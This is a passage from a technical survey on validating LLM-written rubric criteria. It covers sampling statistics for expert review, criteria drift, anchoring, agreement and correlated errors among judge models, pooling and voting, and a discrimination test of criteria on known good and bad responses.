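Shi and colleagues plan a separate study of whether editing a draft saves time compared with judging the patches directly. If a reviewer needed, say, three minutes per criterion, a sample of 300 would take 15 hours, or 45 hours in total if three reviewers each read it. One reviewer would need more than 15,000 hours to read all 305,000 criteria in the study by Gunjal and colleagues.

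### Why people revise criteria after seeing responses

A reviewer who sees only the task and the rubric has to imagine what responses will look like. For *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) built a tool called EvalGen and observed people using it to grade real responses. GPT-4 suggests criteria for a task, and the user edits them, then grades responses as good or bad. EvalGen uses the grades to choose between different ways of checking each criterion.

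Nine people who build products with language models used it for up to 40 minutes each. Their starting task was to extract up to three well-known people or organisations from each of 100 tweets and describe them. Seven chose criteria before grading any responses, and the other two graded five to ten responses first.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad response, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants first required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing more responses, they wanted to require only that most of them were. Another had a rule about hashtags but hadn't considered whether the model could extract "Nike" from "#Nike" until it did so in some responses. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift" because people need criteria to grade responses, but grading also helps them work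 out what their criteria are.

Both participants who graded before choosing criteria found it useful. One said some of the rules they discovered could not have come from the instructions alone. Some participants who chose criteria first regretted it, and one recommended making everybody look at 20 examples before starting.

The study is small, and its participants were developing criteria, not vetting a finished rubric. It shows that drift happens but gives little idea of how often this would affect a specialist who reviews medical or legal criteria. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have stopped the drift, because participants were adapting their criteria to whatever the model produced.

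That adaptation can improve a rubric or weaken it. The participant who noticed the hashtags found a real gap in the instructions. The change from "every" to "most" is more doubtful. The original rule may have been too strict, or the participants may have become used to the model's mistakes. If a developer uses the looser criterion as a reward, training will keep rewarding those mistakes, even in a later model that could have avoided them.

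A reviewer who hasn't seen any responses can still recognise false, duplicate or contradictory criteria, but their approval is weaker evidence that a rubric is complete or that a threshold such as "every" is sensible. A two-pass review addresses this fairly well. The reviewer first checks the criteria against the task and its sources, then reads varied responses and gives a reason for each further change. With those reasons, a second reader can tell whether a change reflects a newly discovered requirement or a lowered standard.

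The project team in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) followed much the same order. After a briefing on how a judge model would apply the criteria, experts reviewed the developers' draft criteria individually and in discussion. They then saw chatbot responses with the judge's ratings and said whether the criteria captured the qualities that mattered.

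An expert who sees the ratings and disagrees with a score may blame the rubric for a mistake by the judge. In *APTER*, experts attribute each such disagreement to one of four causes: a bad response, a wrong verdict, a flawed rubric, or a fault in the broader framework of criteria from which the rubric came. Only the last two are reasons to change the criteria.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose that reviewers find no defects in 300 randomly drawn criteria. The collection may still contain many. If a share p of all criteria is defective, the probability that a sample of n criteria contains no defect is

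(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest defect rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this probability to 0.05 and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 300, the result is 0.0099, or about 1%. For samples of this size, dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same answer. The calculation assumes that the collection is much larger than the sample, but the collection's exact size doesn't affect the rate.

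| Clean sample | Highest plausible defect rate | Defects in a million criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

If a sample of 300 from the 305,000 criteria in the study by Gunjal and colleagues contained no defects, the full set could still contain about 3,000. If these were scattered at random, they would affect about 7% of the 40,000 rubrics. One defect in the sample would raise the upper limit on the defect rate from 1% to about 1.6%, and three would raise it to about 2.6%.

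Expert review usually finds some flawed criteria in a sample. The reviewers for Yifei and colleagues judged that 87% of the criteria deserved at least a sentence in an answer. Across all 160,000 criteria, the other 13% would be about 21,000, though many of these may be unimportant rather than wrong. When the model wrote criteria from the question alone, without a published survey article, reviewers flagged 11% as empty, wrong or unclear. Some of those criteria required a response to cite papers that don't exist.

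Three practical problems can make the 1% limit too low. The most obvious is that reviewers miss defects. If they recognise only 70% of them, the defect rate could be as high as 1.4% even when they find none in a sample of 300. A project can estimate the share that reviewers recognise by adding criteria with known errors to the sample and counting how many they catch.

Defects also cluster within rubrics. If the reference answer about sodium bicarbonate is wrong, several criteria in that rubric may be wrong too. A sample of 40 rubrics averaging 7.5 criteria each therefore provides less information than 300 criteria from different rubrics. The usual correction divides the number of sampled criteria by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the average number of criteria per rubric and r is the correlation between defects in the same rubric. With a correlation of 0.2, the 300 criteria provide about as much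 information as 130 independent ones, and the upper limit on the defect rate rises from 1% to 2.3%.

The third problem is that a team that keeps sampling may eventually get a clean sample by chance. A team might find defects, adjust the author model's instructions, generate new criteria and draw another sample. If the true defect rate stays at 1%, each new sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of containing no defects. Over ten attempts, the chance of at least one such sample is about 40%. The team should therefore report how many samples it drew, as well as the result of the one that passed.

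### Sampling by domain and by weight

A simple random sample can include almost no criteria from a small field. About 7,500 of the 21,400 questions in the collection by Yifei and colleagues concern health, 362 concern the humanities and 55 concern economics. Stratifying the sample, which means drawing a fixed number of criteria from each group, lets reviewers check more criteria from the small groups. The next table compares a simple random sample of 300 criteria with a stratified sample of about 43 from each of the seven domains. It assumes that questions have similar numbers of criteria, and gives the highest plausible defect rate if reviewers find no defects in the sample.

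| Domain | Criteria in a random sample | Limit | Criteria in a stratified sample | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 105 | 3% | 43 | 7% |
| Humanities | 5 | 45% | 43 | 7% |
| Economics | 1 | 95% | 43 | 7% |

The random sample provides almost no information about economics. The stratified sample gives a usable limit on the defect rate in each domain, but its limit for health, which makes up a third of the collection, is weaker than the random sample's. To estimate the overall defect rate from a stratified sample, the researchers must weight each domain's rate by its share of the collection, because a plain average would give economics as much influence as health.

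The choice of reviewers can create the same imbalance. Of the 31 annotators, 15 had expertise in natural language processing and only 4 in biomedicine. Their expertise covered eight fields, while the collection covers 75, so the 87% figure is weak evidence about criteria in the other fields.

Stratifying by weight makes sense when some criteria affect the score much more than others. Suppose that 10% of the criteria carry half of the total weight. A random sample of 300 would include about 30 of these heavy criteria, and if all 30 were sound, up to 9.5% of the heavy group could still be defective. Drawing 150 from the heavy group and 150 from the rest lowers that limit to 2%. The limit for the lighter criteria rises from 1.1% to 2%, which matters little if errors there barely change the score.

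The weights can be wrong, however. In the project freeze example, the recommendation had a weight of only 1, so a sample that favoured heavily weighted criteria would often have skipped the most important one. An expert should check the weights before anyone uses them to draw a sample.

### Omissions are harder to see than errors

In the study by Shi and colleagues, developers deleted text from 39 of the 50 rubrics, modified text in 14 and added something to only 3. Shi and colleagues conclude that the author model tends to write too much and seldom omits requirements. That may be right, since the model had the accepted fix and a template to follow. But the figures would look the same if developers easily noticed unnecessary requirements and overlooked missing ones. The study cannot separate these explanations because nobody listed the requirements independently before reading the draft.

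Deleting criteria does not always make a rubric less complete. Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier system that chooses criteria without human help. For product descriptions, EvalGen used four checks based on criteria that people had chosen and caught 73% of bad responses. SPADE used nine checks and caught 49%. Both wrongly failed 39% of good responses. For medical transcripts, EvalGen's three checks did exactly as well as SPADE's five. The systems also select their checks differently, so human choice may not explain the whole improvement.

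*Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026) describes a procedure that is better suited to finding omissions. Experts criticise the responses rather than the rubric. A model then matches their comments to the existing criteria and adds a new criterion where a comment reveals a gap. The experts don't have to imagine what is missing, because they react to a response that lacks it. However, the procedure keeps or strengthens every existing criterion and cannot remove false or unnecessary ones, so it would complement ordinary review but could not replace it.

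### A draft can influence its reviewer

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a starting point even when it is a poor one. A reviewer who starts with a plausible list of seven criteria may correct the wording of each without asking whether these are the right criteria. Eight of the nine EvalGen participants were pleased that the suggested criteria matched what they wanted. This may be because the suggestions were good, or because they shaped what the participants thought they wanted.

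Shi and colleagues provide indirect evidence that the text people are given affects their judgement. Before the main study, three of them each wrote their own rubrics for five bugs and then judged 52 patches. Their verdicts agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.31 (Fleiss's version, for more than two raters). When two people used the same rubric, agreement rose to between 0.53 and 0.84. When one person judged the same patches with two different rubrics, the verdicts agreed only moderately, at 0.35 to 0.49.

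People are supposed to follow a rubric when they apply it, so its influence on them is not strictly anchoring. But reviewers who start from the same draft may agree because they share it, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that the rubric is right.

Shaik and colleagues tried to reduce anchoring in part of their benchmark by having one organisation write the questions and answers and another write the criteria. They did not measure whether this reduced anchoring. To test for anchoring directly, researchers could randomly assign specialists either to list the task's requirements before opening the draft rubric or to open it immediately. If the draft lacked several known requirements, the difference in how many each group restored would measure the effect of seeing the draft first.

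Listing the requirements first is a sensible precaution, and the extra work is easier to justify for a sample than for a whole collection.

### When the model knows more than the reviewer

An author model may write a correct criterion that its reviewer cannot assess. The reviewer may delete it because it looks strange or approve it because it looks sophisticated. The results from Shaik and colleagues make this a realistic concern. On questions about the contents of Excel files, human annotators reached 45.9% accuracy and the best model reached 72.6%. On Word files, the figures were 78.6% and 91.5%.

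These annotators had general office skills and read each file once, so the gap would probably be smaller for specialists with more time. Checking a proposed answer is also often easier than finding it. Still, the figures are some evidence that a hurried reviewer could reject correct criteria about a large spreadsheet. A proper test would give reviewers a mix of correct and subtly false criteria from a stronger model and record how often they accept each kind.

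Sometimes the model's only advantage over the reviewer is access to a source. In the study by Goel and colleagues, the model had the full research paper when it wrote the criteria. A reviewer given the same paper and a reference to the relevant passage can check whether the passage supports the criterion. Reviewers can use the accepted fix for a bug, or the survey article behind a question, in the same way. This doesn't help when the source is too difficult for the reviewer or when the criterion depends on a long chain of reasoning.

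Reviewers should be able to answer "cannot judge", and the project should not count that answer as approval. Suppose reviewers can judge 270 of 300 sampled criteria and find no defects in them. The upper limit of about 1% on the defect rate then applies only to the kind of criteria they could judge. The other 30 make up 10% of the sample, and any number of them may be wrong. They are also likely to be the most technical criteria, so dropping them all would bias the rubrics towards what the available reviewers already understand. A more specialised expert should review them before any are dropped.

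## Agreement among independent models

Specialists' time is expensive, so many projects use additional models to check criteria instead. Agreement can mean that several models propose the same criterion, that several judge models give the same verdict on it, or that one judge model gives the same verdict when run again.

Comparing criteria from different author models mainly checks their content. If one model misreads the lease and writes C3 as "states 30 days' notice", the others will probably write 60, and the conflict shows that at least one model is wrong. Another model may also include the ban on pets if the first omitted it.

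Comparing judges mainly checks a criterion's wording. Judges would probably disagree about C2, "is written in clear English", because it is subjective, but agree about C3 even though it is false. Their agreement therefore cannot show whether a criterion is false, irrelevant or duplicated, or whether one is missing.

Running the same judge repeatedly is the least informative check, because a verdict that changes between runs may mean that the criterion is vague or that the judge is erratic.

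### One judge, several runs

*FinResearchBench II* gave a judge a financial report and its whole rubric, often more than 100 criteria, and ran the same prompt three times. The verdict changed between runs for 9% of the 6,625 criteria checked. The rate was 10.0% for criteria about insight and 6.9% for criteria about following instructions, so even fairly concrete criteria sometimes got unstable verdicts.

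The choice of judge can make a much larger difference. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) had five models each score the same news summaries three times. Two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 gave different scores 2% of the time, compared with 25% for GPT-6 Luna.

A stable verdict can still be wrong. One criterion that Han and Kim tested requires that a response ask the user no follow-up questions. They applied it to a response made up entirely of follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the response failed, then marked the criterion as satisfied. Haiku ran at a setting that removes nearly all randomness, so it would probably have made the same mistake if asked again. GPT-6 Luna, from a different company, also marked the criterion as satisfied.

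### Pooling and voting

A project with drafts from several author models can pool them, keeping every criterion and merging duplicates, to protect against omissions. It can also hold a vote, keeping only the criteria that appear in several drafts, to protect against errors.

Suppose three authors work independently, and each includes a given necessary criterion 60% of the time and a given false one 10% of the time.

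| Rule | Chance of keeping the necessary criterion | Chance of keeping the false one |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 94% | 27% |
| Keep what two authors propose | 65% | 3% |
| Keep what all three propose | 22% | 0.1% |

No rule does well at both keeping correct criteria that only one model wrote and removing errors that only one model made. If only one model includes the ban on pets, pooling keeps that criterion and either form of voting deletes it. But pooling also keeps the incorrect "30 days" when only one model writes it.

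### Pooling criteria from different models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, used pooling to build rubrics for about 110,000 questions in medicine, science, writing, chat and instruction following. Models including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote separate drafts, each working from the question, a reference response and a list of rules for good criteria. A model then merged the drafts. Finally, a model compared two high-scoring responses and added stricter criteria that might tell them apart.

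To find out what each step contributed, Li and colleagues trained a model with rubrics from successive versions of the process and tested it on two medical benchmarks.

| Rubrics used for training | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 alone | 60.9 | 71.7 |
| With a reference response and rules for good criteria | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| With criteria pooled from several models | 65.0 | 75.6 |
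| With stricter criteria added | 66.2 | 79.5 |

Pooling added 1.2 points on one benchmark and 1.5 on the other, roughly half as much as the reference response and rules had added. Both gains are small, and each figure is a single score without a margin of error. The comparison did not test pooling several drafts from GPT-5.1 alone, so the improvement may come from having more criteria rather than from using different models.

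The merging model may combine two criteria only if they mean exactly the same thing, in which case it keeps the higher of the two weights. "Verify code compiles" and "verify code compiles without warnings" stay separate, as do criteria with different thresholds. This rule preserves useful distinctions, but it would also keep both C1 and C3, because 60 days and 30 days are different values. Its instructions include checking that each criterion is relevant to the question, but not that it is true.

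Merging criteria that are not exact duplicates can make results worse. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) generated criteria from several roles and normally removed only exact duplicates. When a model instead merged overlapping criteria and deleted conflicting ones, results worsened for every model tested, by more than 12 points on both benchmarks for the GPT-OSS models. The paper suggests that the merge removed criteria that only one role had thought of. Merging is therefore safe only when two criteria are duplicates, and a model may not be good at recognising that.

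Without merging, a pool of criteria grows quickly, and so does the work of judging against it. In *Rubricon* (2026), combining five drafts increased the average rubric from 20.6 to 103.2 criteria, so a judge had to give five times as many verdicts. The correlation with human-written rubrics rose from 0.364 to 0.402. Adding and pruning criteria selectively raised the correlation to 0.428 and kept the average rubric to only 32.3 criteria.

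### Frequency is a poor guide to importance

Voting assumes that independent models will repeat the important criteria. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, tested a related assumption on legal reviews of company acquisitions. They had GPT-5.6 Sol search the documents in five ways, such as going through contract provisions or following one name across several files. On four test tasks, the pooled criteria from these searches covered 87.6% of those in the expert rubrics.

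They then ranked the criteria in each pool by similarity to their five nearest neighbours, which put recurring ideas first. The top 60 covered only 34.9% of the expert rubrics. Choosing 60 criteria with the expert rubrics in view reached the full 87.6%, so the pool contained the right criteria, but ranking by recurrence missed many of them.

This is a harsher test than a vote among different authors, because all the criteria came from one model and the ranking favoured near-copies of the same idea, which took up places among the 60. A vote that counted each idea once would probably do better. The same model also decided which criteria matched the experts', and no person checked its decisions. Still, the gap is large enough that deleting criteria by vote looks risky. A vote could remove a specialist requirement that only one author noticed, which may be the most valuable criterion in the pool.

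The study also gives some support to using varied authors for the criteria. A new way of searching the documents raised coverage by 6 to 10 percentage points, while generating more criteria the same way added at most 1.5. Giving one model different instructions may therefore provide some of the variety that projects hope to get from different models.

### Criteria that other models apply differently

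Two rubric writers can use the same words to mean different things. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) tested this with a framework called GER-Eval. Five models wrote general criteria such as "coherence" and "accuracy" for four kinds of text, then used those criteria to score examples. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which are now old, so newer models may agree more closely.

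The models wrote coherent criteria, and each applied its own fairly consistently. A model's scores with and without worked examples in the prompt agreed more than 60% of the time in 15 of 20 model-dataset combinations, though the lowest agreement was 41%.

Siro and colleagues then had all the models apply criteria written by GPT-4o or Llama. They report Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among several raters and equals 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. The table gives the range of alpha across criteria.

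| Author model | Replies in a conversation | Biomedical summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 0.73 to 0.81 | −0.04 to 0.16 |
| GPT-4o | 0.39 to 0.78 | −0.11 to 0.18 |

The judges largely agreed about whether a reply was coherent or engaging, but hardly agreed about biomedical summaries. The lowest agreement value, −0.11, was for correct use of terminology. An evaluator who read only the criterion names would have missed this low agreement, since "accuracy" and "coverage" are obvious criteria for a medical summary.

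Poor criteria may not fully explain the low agreement. When the models applied the human-written criteria that came with each dataset, their scores correlated at 0.77 to 0.82 with human scores for conversation, but at only −0.09 to 0.30 with expert scores for biomedical summaries. Low agreement among judges is therefore a reason to examine a criterion but weak grounds for deleting it, especially in a technical field.

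### Unanimous verdicts on ten reports

FinResearchBench II used agreement among judges to filter its 14,450 candidate criteria. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview applied each criterion to all ten reports on its question. The paper kept a criterion only if the three judges agreed on every report and at least one report met the criterion and at least one did not.

| Stage | Criteria left | Share of the original |
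|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 14,450 | 100% |
| Judges unanimous on all ten reports | 3,687 | 25.5% |
| Also separates the reports | 2,600 | 18.0% |

Of the 1,087 criteria that failed the second filter, every report satisfied 1,056 and no report satisfied the other 31. The models that write the criteria evidently produce many that are easy to meet.

Before filtering, the researchers had three financial analysts, each with about ten years' experience, give verdicts on 4,052 criterion-report pairs. When the models were unanimous, the analysts were also unanimous 83.4% of the time. When both groups were unanimous, they gave the same verdict in 98.7% of cases. When the models split, the analysts split 60.2% of the time.

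These results support using the three models as judges. They provide little evidence about whether the criteria are right, because the analysts, like the models, judged only whether a report satisfied each criterion as written. The paper acknowledges that its "gold" criteria are reproducible and informative but not independently proven correct.

Suppose that judges disagree about only C2 in the lease rubric. The first filter deletes C2, and the second deletes C4 and C5 because both summaries state the deposit. That leaves C1, the false C3, and C6, which rewards headings. The good summary now scores 1/3 and the bad one 2/3, so filtering has widened the bad summary's lead from 0.17 to 0.33.

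With more summaries, at least one would probably omit the deposit, and C4 would then survive. C3 and C6 would also survive, because judges can easily apply both and only some summaries satisfy each.

### A softer rule than unanimity

Strict unanimity also deletes good criteria, and it deletes more of them as the number of responses grows. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, explain why. Suppose that each of K judges gives a wrong verdict with probability ε, independently of the others. They all agree on one response if they are all right or all wrong, so the chance that they agree on all M responses is

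[(1 − ε)ᴷ + εᴷ]ᴹ

With three judges and ten reports, an error rate of only 4.5% is enough to produce the 25.5% survival rate in FinResearchBench II. At the same error rate, about 6.5% of equally good criteria would survive with 20 reports and 0.4% with 40, because the judges would have more chances to make a mistake.

Chen, Sun and colleagues instead estimate how often judges agree on a criterion. If all the judges agree on a out of n responses, its score is

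(a + 1) / (n + 2)

The added 1 and 2 pull the score towards 0.5 when there are few reports. At the strictest setting, a criterion stays if its score is at least 0.80. A criterion with unanimous verdicts on nine of ten reports scores 10/12, or 0.83, and stays, although the strict rule would have deleted it. A criterion with unanimous verdicts on eight of ten scores 0.75 and is deleted. Unlike the strict rule, this one does not become steadily harsher as reports are added.

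On financial tasks that require a decision, the new rule kept 286 of 624 criteria, and agreement with the reference labels (Cohen's kappa) rose from 0.85 to 0.97. The reference labels also came from models, and choosing criteria on which models agree naturally raises agreement among models, so the increase is less impressive.

JudgmentBench, a set of legal tasks, provides a better test because it has human labels. Deleting disputed criteria there raised agreement between models and people from a kappa of 0.604 to 0.743. But the score of an individual criterion poorly predicted agreement with people, with a correlation of 0.13. In finance, where models supplied the labels, the correlations were 0.59 and 0.56.

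The judges were also too lenient. They gave a verdict of "satisfied" in 55.6% to 62.9% of legal judgments, compared with 47.1% for people. Filtering by agreement cannot remove a bias that all the judges share.

The method needs at least three judges. With only two, it gave no improvement on HealthBench or another benchmark. It also cannot add missing criteria, because it only selects from those it is given.

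### Rewriting the criteria that judges dispute

Deleting a disputed criterion may remove something important, so an evaluator might prefer to clarify it. Han and Kim tested whether models could clarify such criteria without human help. They fixed their hypotheses and statistical tests in a version-controlled protocol before the evaluation began but did not use an outside registry.

The experiment used three datasets with existing human scores. SummEval contains news summaries that experts scored for four qualities. A HealthBench collection contains medical conversations with physicians' verdicts. USR contains conversational replies that annotators scored for six qualities. The starting rubrics were the human annotation guidelines, so the experiment tests how models repair existing wording rather than how well they write new criteria.

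The judges were three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The procedure had four steps.

1. Claude Opus 5.5 split the SummEval and USR guidelines into separate clauses. With the 34 existing HealthBench criteria, that made 75.
2. The five judges applied every clause to a development set, which contained a fifth of the source texts.
3. For each clause, the researchers calculated how often pairs of judges gave different verdicts. They then selected the most disputed clauses, up to five for each quality and never more than half.
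4. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote each selected clause after reading the cases that had divided the judges and their reasons. Where possible, it also received examples that all five judges had passed or failed, to attach to the clause.

Any rewriting might increase agreement, perhaps just by adding examples. As a control, Han and Kim had the same editor rewrite 23 clauses chosen at random from those the procedure had not selected, the same number as in the targeted edits. The judges then scored the remaining texts with six versions of the guidelines, including the original, the targeted edits and the random edits.

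The next table gives the nine main comparisons, with 95% intervals in brackets. Han and Kim decided in advance to count a change in alpha as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its interval excluded zero.

| Dataset | Alpha, compared with the original | Alpha, compared with random edits | Agreement with people, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
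| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

On SummEval, the targeted edits made the judges agree more with each other, and the random edits did not. This means that checking for disagreement had found clauses the judges read differently. But the judges' agreement with the experts did not detectably change.

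The other two datasets gave null results. The drop in agreement with physicians on HealthBench was not significant once Han and Kim corrected for nine comparisons. The rise in alpha on USR was smaller than the threshold.

The SummEval result is probably due to the editor knowing that the judges disagreed but not which reading the experts had in mind. For example, suppose an editor rewrites "is written in clear English" as "has no sentence longer than 20 words". All five judges can now agree on whether a response meets the criterion, but if the tenant wanted the legal terms explained, the criterion tests the wrong thing.

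Agreement with people was also lower after the targeted edits than after the random ones on all three datasets, by 0.022, 0.007 and 0.012. All three intervals include zero, so this only weakly suggests that targeted edits can do harm.

The null results are weaker evidence against the procedure. Only 15% of the HealthBench items used an edited criterion, so overall agreement could not change much. USR is small, and judges already agreed on several of its qualities. Han and Kim also did not test whether the conditions were equivalent, so a small improvement in agreement with people remains possible. The editor and three of the five judges were Claude models, which may have helped those judges read the new wording the same way.

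They advise using disagreement between models to find unclear clauses, then using a few human labels or the original instructions to decide what each one should mean. This is a sensible division of work because the models check all the clauses and people only have to settle the disputed ones.

### How shared errors defeat a vote

Both voting and unanimity work best when models make different mistakes. Suppose three author models must decide whether the lease allows pets, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is

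0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Suppose each model is still wrong 10% of the time, but half of its errors come from a common source that misleads all three at once. All three are then wrong together at least 5% of the time, about 50 times as often as if their errors were independent. Adding more models that share this source can't bring that rate below 5%, whereas ten models with independent errors would all be wrong in only one case in ten billion.

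The common source could be in the models' training data or in the prompt. If the reference answer behind the rubric on severe acidosis were wrong, three author models that had read it would probably agree on the wrong dose. One precaution is to have an extra author model work without the reference answer and to check the source if any facts conflict.

Studies of judges suggest that a 5% common source is not an extreme assumption. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.47 in the lease example.

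Hossain and colleagues convert the correlation into an effective number of judges, using the same correction as for defects that cluster within a rubric. They divide the number of judges, n, by 1 + (n − 1)r, where r is the average correlation between the judges' errors. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from five smaller open models, each with two different prompts, had a correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were equivalent to 2.18. They were all wrong together on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

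Hossain and colleagues tested six frontier models and found that errors were about as strongly correlated between companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40), so using models from different companies did not make the errors more independent. Adding five smaller open models doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 but did not improve accuracy. A majority of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

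Shared errors can be much rarer when the question is concrete. In FinResearchBench II, the three models and the three analysts reached opposite unanimous verdicts in only 38 of 2,867 cases, or 1.3%. That is still far more than chance would produce. If the models erred independently at the 4.5% rate that Chen, Sun and colleagues estimated, we would expect all three to be wrong together in fewer than one of the 2,867 cases. Some of the 38 may be the analysts' mistakes.

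All these measurements concern judges, and models that write criteria may behave differently. Writing a criterion is a more open task than giving a verdict, so they have more ways to differ. But they often work from the same reference answer, which could lead them to make the same mistake.

### The human labels needed to find shared errors

More votes from the same kinds of model cannot reveal an error those models share. A project also needs some cases in which a person has independently established the right answer. For author models, this means having a specialist check the criterion against the lease, the research paper or the medical evidence, preferably before seeing the models' votes. Preferences between two responses would not be enough, because a person can prefer the better response without noticing that a criterion is false.

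The sample should come from criteria on which the authors agree. Disagreements are already visible, whereas a shared error looks exactly like a sound criterion. In the example with three authors, about 0.14% of unanimous answers would be wrong if errors were independent, compared with 5.8% if the authors had the common source. (The second figure is higher than 5% because it leaves out the cases where the authors disagree.)

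A sample of 100 unanimous criteria would usually be enough to distinguish these two situations. A specialist would find at least two errors in the sample 98% of the time with the common source, but less than 1% of the time with independent errors. At three minutes per criterion, the check would take about five hours. A collection that covers several fields needs a sample from each, because authors may share errors in medicine but not in law.

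One hundred labels are too few to show which models share which errors. A model that is wrong 10% of the time makes only about ten mistakes in a random sample of 100, so estimates of how often two particular models err together would be rough. Hossain and colleagues also used sets of 100 labelled examples to choose between majority voting and more elaborate methods, and their procedure selected majority voting on each of eight fact-checking datasets. Labels may therefore be more useful for deciding how far to trust a majority vote than for finding a better way to combine the models' votes.

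Labeling existing criteria cannot reveal a requirement that every author missed. In the study of company acquisitions, the pool still lacked about 12% of the experts' criteria even after GPT-5.6 Sol searched the documents in five ways. Karkehabadi and colleagues could measure that gap only because lawyers had already written complete rubrics for the same tasks.

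## Testing criteria on good and bad responses

A false criterion can be clearly worded, and every judge may agree on how to apply it. Testing it on responses whose quality is already known can expose it. If bad responses satisfy a criterion more often than good ones, the criterion, the judge's verdicts or the sorting of responses into good and bad is probably wrong.

The evaluator first collects responses to the task and sorts them into good and bad without using the rubric. A judge then applies each criterion to each response. A criterion's discrimination is

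discrimination = (share of good responses that satisfy it) − (share of bad responses that satisfy it)

A criterion's discrimination index ranges from −1 to 1. Examiners use the same calculation to find exam questions that weak candidates answer correctly more often than strong ones. The evaluator keeps criteria with clearly positive values and repairs or drops those with negative values, which are misaligned. A value near zero needs a closer look, because the criterion may be irrelevant or every response in the pool may satisfy it.

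### The lease criteria on eight summaries

Suppose the tenant has four good summaries of the lease and four bad ones. All the good ones give the correct notice period, the deposit and the ban on pets, and two of them use headings. Among the bad ones, two give the notice period as 30 days, one gives it as 60 and one omits it. Two of the four give the deposit, three use headings and none mentions pets.

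| Criterion | Good summaries that pass | Bad summaries that pass | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 "states 60 days' notice" | 4 | 1 | 0.75 |
| C2 "is written in clear English" | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| C3 "states 30 days' notice" | 0 | 2 | −0.5 |
| C4 "gives the deposit" | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| C5 "says how much the deposit is" | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| C6 "uses headings" | 2 | 3 | −0.25 |

The test catches C3 without anyone comparing that criterion with the lease. Someone still needed the lease to sort the summaries, so the test moves the factual checking from the criteria to the responses. C4 and C5 get the same verdict on all eight summaries, which suggests that they are duplicates.

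If one more good summary had used headings, C6's discrimination would be zero. In a pool this small, a criterion unrelated to quality that each response has a 50% chance of satisfying has a 36% chance of a negative value and a 14% chance of a value of 0.5 or more. Headings don't matter to the tenant, which is a better reason to delete C6 than its discrimination value.

The rubric has no criterion for the ban on pets, so the table has no row that could show the omission. The totals don't show it either, because every bad summary already fails C1 or C4. A bad summary with the right notice period and deposit would have passed every sound criterion, showing that one was missing, but this pool doesn't contain such a summary.

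With equal weights, the difference between the average good score and the average bad score is the mean of the criteria's discriminations. Under the original six criteria, the averages are 0.75 and 0.58, a difference of 0.17. Deleting C3 and C6 raises the difference to 0.44. Deleting C2 as well raises it to 0.58, but only because the score is then averaged over three criteria instead of four. A larger difference therefore does not always mean a better rubric.

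### Deciding which responses are good

Human preferences are the most direct source of labels. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of responses to find about 20 criteria that apply across many tasks. A model reads 1,000 pairs from a collection, lists the qualities on which the two responses differ, and merges similar ones. Choosing the most frequent qualities isn't enough, because a frequent quality may not predict which response people prefer. Length, for example, may distinguish many pairs, but if the longer response wins only about half of them, its discrimination is close to zero.

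Roy and colleagues kept only criteria on which the preferred response scored higher in at least a set share of the pairs. This raised judges' accuracy on new pairs from 65.0% to 68.6%, averaged over four collections, three judges and two prompts. Combining the same results another way gives a gain of 2.8 points (interval 2.0 to 3.6). The smallest judge, Qwen3-32B, still did better with no rubric. The selected criteria were also less well formed, passing an average of 3.83 of 5 checks, compared with 4.21 before selection.

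A preference applies to a whole response, so a person may prefer a polished summary and miss that it gives the wrong notice period. People also may not have produced all of the labels. Roy and colleagues describe all four collections as human preferences, but the title of the paper that introduced one of them, UltraFeedback, describes it as AI feedback.

Testing criteria on responses from a stronger and a weaker model requires no human labels. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* proposes a method called recursive rubric decomposition (RRD), which discards criteria that favour responses from Llama 3 8B over those from GPT-4o. The method assumes that the larger model's response is usually better.

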